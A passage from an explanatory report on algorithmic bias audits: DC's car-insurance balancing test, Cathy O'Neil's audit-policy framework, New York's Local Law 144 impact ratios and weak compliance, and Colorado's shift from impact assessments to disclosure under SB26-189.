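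DISB overreached in the other direction when its summary said there is "no evidence" that Black and Hispanic drivers are riskier or more accident-prone. The study found more at-fault accidents among Black drivers and more than twice as many claims as among white drivers. Worse roads, heavier traffic or a lack of off-street parking might explain these differences, and DISB was right to call for research into the causes. The Consumer Federation of America also asked for that research and suggested poorly maintained infrastructure as a possible cause.

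### What DC has done since

The study did not lead directly to any change in prices. At the outset, in its *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, DISB promised that the results would not decide any particular rate proposal and that it would not publish data on individual companies, so drivers can't find out which insurers have the widest gaps. DISB also promised to propose legislation if it determined that certain factors had led to unintentional bias.

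In January 2026 it proposed a balancing test for car insurance. Legal Aid DC (2026), which represents low-income residents, describes three "sieves" for deciding which factors insurers may use. One admits factors with a rational explanation, such as driving record. Another admits certain factors because insurers have historically used them. The third is the balancing test, which is a ratio:

Ratio = (information about risk that the factor adds) / (amount of the premium gap that the factor explains away)

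A high ratio favors the insurer, as in ORCAA's slides, but the slides divided by how well race predicts the factor. A factor strongly linked to race but with almost no effect on prices would look bad under the slides' version and harmless under DC's. DC's version seems better if the concern is what people pay.

NAMIC's *Draft Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2026), a June 30 letter to the commissioner, traces DISB's proposed test to O'Neil's law review article with Appel and Sargeant. NAMIC wants DISB to withdraw the test or revise it substantially because DISB has not fully defined either half of the ratio or said what value would pass.

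NAMIC also objects that the result can depend on the order in which DISB tests the factors. Suppose credit score and homeownership would each explain $60 of the gap alone, but only $80 together, because they overlap. Whichever factor DISB tests first would account for $60, and the other for $20. Their contributions to predicting risk would shift in the same way, so a factor could pass in one order and fail in the other. DISB could average the results over every order, but it would have to write that into the test.

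The American Academy of Actuaries argued in *Automobile Insurance Balancing Test* (2026) that the two halves of the ratio aren't comparable and that regulators should use judgment to weigh them. It also warned that insurers barred from using a factor might turn to similar variables when deciding whom to market to or accept. Companies less able to do this could be left with the riskier customers.

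The actuaries and Legal Aid DC agree that DISB should not exempt factors just because they are familiar. The academy wants every variable tested. Legal Aid DC notes that redlining, the practice of denying services to Black neighborhoods, also had a long history and plenty of data behind it. If DISB counted credit scores as a historical factor, its test would miss the most disputed factor.

DISB is also trying to fill gaps in its data. In February 2026 it published a draft request for claims records. The American Academy of Actuaries, in *Data Call* (2026), read the draft as covering only policies with claims. Without records of the other policies, DISB could not calculate how often drivers make a claim. NAMIC added that the draft did not expressly ask for the premium and rating information a balancing test would need. Unless DISB widened the request, it could learn more about why people claim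 and still not know how much of the $271 comes from credit.

A separate draft bill would ban proxy discrimination in telematics programs, in which insurers use devices and phone apps to track driving. DISB would accept hard braking as an explanation for higher prices because it is plainly connected to crashes. Insurers have argued that credit scores are linked to hard braking, but DISB wants a balancing test for any such stand-in. The Consumer Federation of America's *Telematics Data Use in Automobile Insurance Regulation Amendment Act of 2025* (2026) supports the ban but warns that charging more for night driving could penalize people of color, who are more likely to work night shifts. The group also wants insurers that track how a customer drives to stop using that customer's credit score.

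## What does she want from an audit law, and does New York's hiring law provide it?

Regulators in Colorado and DC have struggled to decide what result an insurer's algorithm needs to pass a test. O'Neil thinks whoever writes an audit policy should deal with that question and several others. She explained how in *Auditing as policy* (2023), a short note for the competition committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD neither commissioned nor vetted it.

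### Designing a cockpit

O'Neil compares writing an audit policy to designing the cockpit of an airplane. The designers work out what could go wrong in flight, install a dial for each danger, and give the pilots a procedure for checking the dials and correcting course. A car's dashboard looks different because driving has different dangers. For the same reason, she argues, no regulation can be very explicit about what an accountable algorithm looks like. A doctor might use a risk score for type 2 diabetes to keep a patient well, while an employer might use the same score as a pretext for not hiring someone. Audits of these two uses would look for different harms.

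An audit starts with a list of harms. Each item names a group, often a protected class, and an outcome, such as access to jobs or credit, where it would be a problem if that group did worse. In hiring, O'Neil worries about false negatives, the qualified candidates an algorithm rejects. She also wants policymakers to rank the harms, with matters of life and death first, and she praises the European Union's AI Act for sorting systems by risk.

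ORCAA draws up its lists with a grid called the Ethical Matrix, which has a row for each group of stakeholders and a column for each concern. A matrix for hiring software might have a row for disabled applicants and a column for wrongful rejection. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the 2025 slides for a California Assembly committee, the auditor asks the stakeholders about their legal and ethical concerns and colors the cells to show the main risks and trade-offs. The auditor then develops statistical tests and remedies for the most important ones. The result depends heavily on whom the auditor asks. O'Neil recommends an ethical review board that includes many stakeholders.

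Next, each harm needs at least one measurement. In O'Neil's example, an algorithm scores candidates from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers, and managers then choose whom to interview. To check for bias against women, an auditor could compare men's and women's average scores, the share of each sex in each tier, or the share who get interviews. She suggests that an audit might need all three, since each can miss something. Suppose half the men score 90, the other half score 30, and every woman scores 60. Both sexes average 60, but if the high tier starts at 80, it contains only men.

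Finally, the policy has to settle the procedure. O'Neil's list of questions includes:

- which companies and algorithms the policy covers
- who may carry out an audit, and who reads the report
- how often audits take place
- whether there is a threshold for an acceptable result
- what happens if the audit finds a problem

She doesn't insist on a numerical threshold in every case. The California slides emphasize thresholds more, since their last step is to set targets, which can be absolute or relative and can change over time. They also add "redlines" to the cockpit and distinguish a warning from an intervention.

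Her example of a policy that fits this framework is Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in how housing ads were displayed. The harm was that people of some races or one sex might see fewer of the ads. According to the California slides, this was measured by comparing the people eligible to see an ad with the people who saw it. If women made up 50 percent of those eligible and 40 percent of those who saw the ad, the gap would be ten percentage points. The settlement set targets that tightened over time, with an independent monitor to check them.

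O'Neil writes that her approach works "pretty well" for something as narrow as a hiring algorithm. It works less well for ChatGPT or Facebook's newsfeed, which she says nobody can audit comprehensively. For those, she would choose high-risk combinations of group and harm, such as teenagers and disordered eating, and deal with them one at a time. This is a large concession, because an auditor who has checked a chatbot for one such harm can't say much about whether it is safe in general.

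### What New York measures

New York's Local Law 144 covers hiring algorithms, the kind O'Neil thinks auditors can handle. Her OECD note doesn't discuss the law, and the comparison that follows is not hers.

The main figure in a Local Law 144 audit is the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), give a simple example. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job, the tool selects 50 men and 40 women:

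Women's impact ratio = women's selection rate / highest group's selection rate = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

The men's ratio is 1 because their rate is the highest. The auditor also calculates these ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in this example is exactly 0.80.

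When a tool scores candidates without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This method can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 1. If nine of the ten highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those ten, the selection rates are 9 percent for men and 1 percent for women, for a ratio of 0.11. Employers with many applicants are likely to set their cutoffs far above the median. NYU Langone, for example, had 29 applications for each post.

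For the first of O'Neil's steps, New York named a short list of harms. An audit has to show whether a tool favors one sex or some racial and ethnic groups, but it doesn't have to cover age, disability, or O'Neil's own example, false negatives (qualified applicants the tool rejects). Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women are qualified for a job. The tool selects 50 men, all qualified, and 50 women, only 30 of them qualified. The impact ratio is a perfect 1 because the tool selects men and women at the same rate, but it has rejected 10 of the 60 qualified men (17 percent) and 30 of the 60 qualified women (50 percent).

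The city had a practical reason to choose the simpler measure. To count false negatives, an auditor has to know which rejected candidates were qualified, but an employer never sees those people do the job. Recruiters could review a sample of rejected applications, but this would cost more, and the recruiters might be biased too.

A low impact ratio can also have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in experience between groups. O'Neil's Explainable Fairness procedure would adjust for that, but Local Law 144 requires only the unadjusted ratio.

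New York answered several of O'Neil's procedural questions, including how often audits take place and who sees the results. But the city set neither a threshold nor a remedy, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The published summary might also help a rejected applicant sue under another law, which gives employers with bad results a reason not to publish them.

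### What employers have published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job seekers. Consumer Reports, one of the organizations behind the study, states in *New Research* that the 267 of these employers with openings in the city at the time had posted 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

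These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. A company without a report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if its output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. The law applies if a score counts for 40 percent of a decision and two interviews count for 30 percent each, but not if all three count equally. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and an outsider can't check how either weighs the score. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law.

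Nearly all the audits the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because employers with worse results may have kept them private. An employer could pay at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably conclude that breaking Local Law 144 is the cheaper risk.

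Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The city had expected the law to work mainly through publicity, with job seekers learning about biased tools and employers and vendors improving them in response. According to the study, industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The study relies heavily on auditors, who would get more business from a broader law, and some of its authors had commented on the draft rules. But the students' search, which didn't depend on auditors' opinions, also suggests that few employers think the law applies to them.

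By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 published reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 had audits they could find. The city keeps no central collection, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. Some employers or auditors had posted new audits over old ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results and made it hard to see whether a tool had improved.

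Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and a fairly small amount of missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. It also selects 10 of another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 55 out of 150, or 37 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could violate the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data this way. In her OECD note, O'Neil suggests filling such gaps with surveys, other datasets or inference. New York doesn't accept inferred data, which avoids errors in guessing people's race but leaves the gaps in place.

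In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how DCWP, the city department in charge, had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticized, among other things, the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. Complaints were a poor basis for enforcing this law because a job seeker usually can't tell whether an employer's tool falls under it.

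The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine has emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

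Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but to add a threshold or a measure of false negatives, the City Council would have to amend the law, or DCWP would have to change its rules where the law allows. The Council's newest measure on the subject, *Local Law No. 25* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees and leaves Local Law 144 unchanged.

### Who chooses the auditor?

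Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, meaning one with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. A public commenter warned DCWP in January 2023 that auditors might favor large clients. The commenter noted that financial auditors have to follow rules of their own and wanted the same for firms that audit AI.

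ORCAA has this conflict whenever it sells a Local Law 144 audit, but it didn't in DC, where its client was the regulator. The public has more reason to trust an auditor whom the audited company can't replace, even if ORCAA is equally careful in both roles. In her OECD note, O'Neil asks who should be allowed to conduct audits but doesn't answer, and she doesn't propose who should pay for them.

A lenient auditor can do harm without falsifying anything. Gerchick and colleagues describe a worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most flattering result. An employer that can choose from several years of applications might find one year in which the impact ratio was above 0.8. An audit law could prevent some of this by specifying the period to audit and requiring the auditor to report every result.

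The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives a company credit for work it hasn't done. Its main example is a review of Facebook's effect on civil rights, which the company commissioned in 2018. Two years later, the auditors published 89 pages of severe criticism. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and nothing obliged it to adopt any. The audit lacked a binding remedy, as New York's law does, and an independent auditor would not have supplied one.

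### Colorado moves from assessment to disclosure

Colorado has moved further away from O'Neil's approach. In 2024 it passed SB24-205, a general law on AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026) says the law required risk management programs and annual impact assessments. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Moves to Replace AI Bias Audit Law With New Transparency Framework* (2026) says, less precisely, that it required bias audits. A company can do an impact assessment of its own system, whereas New York requires an independent auditor.

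Colorado replaced the law before anyone could see how well those assessments would work. Businesses objected that the requirements were unworkable, and legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, together with the US Department of Justice, arguing that the law forced developers to build the state's views into their products. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB26-189, on May 14.

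The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the risk programs and annual assessments. From January 1, 2027, companies will have to tell people when they use automated technology to influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, where commercially reasonable. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

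These rights could help someone like Kyle Behm, whose application went nowhere after a personality test. He could have learned that software played a part and asked a person to review the decision. But SB26-189 does not require companies to compare results across groups, the kind of monitoring O'Neil likens to the dials in a cockpit. A woman may learn why a tool counted against her and still have no way of knowing whether it rejects women more often than men. Companies remain liable under the state's discrimination laws, so some may run such comparisons anyway.

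Insurers subject to SB21-169, the 2021 insurance law on which ORCAA advised the state, automatically count as complying with SB26-189 in their insurance business, but they still have to follow it when they hire people. That left discrimination in prices and claims to the older law, even though the state had not adopted a test to go with it. The legislature did give the insurance commissioner explicit power to write new rules on what insurers must tell their customers.
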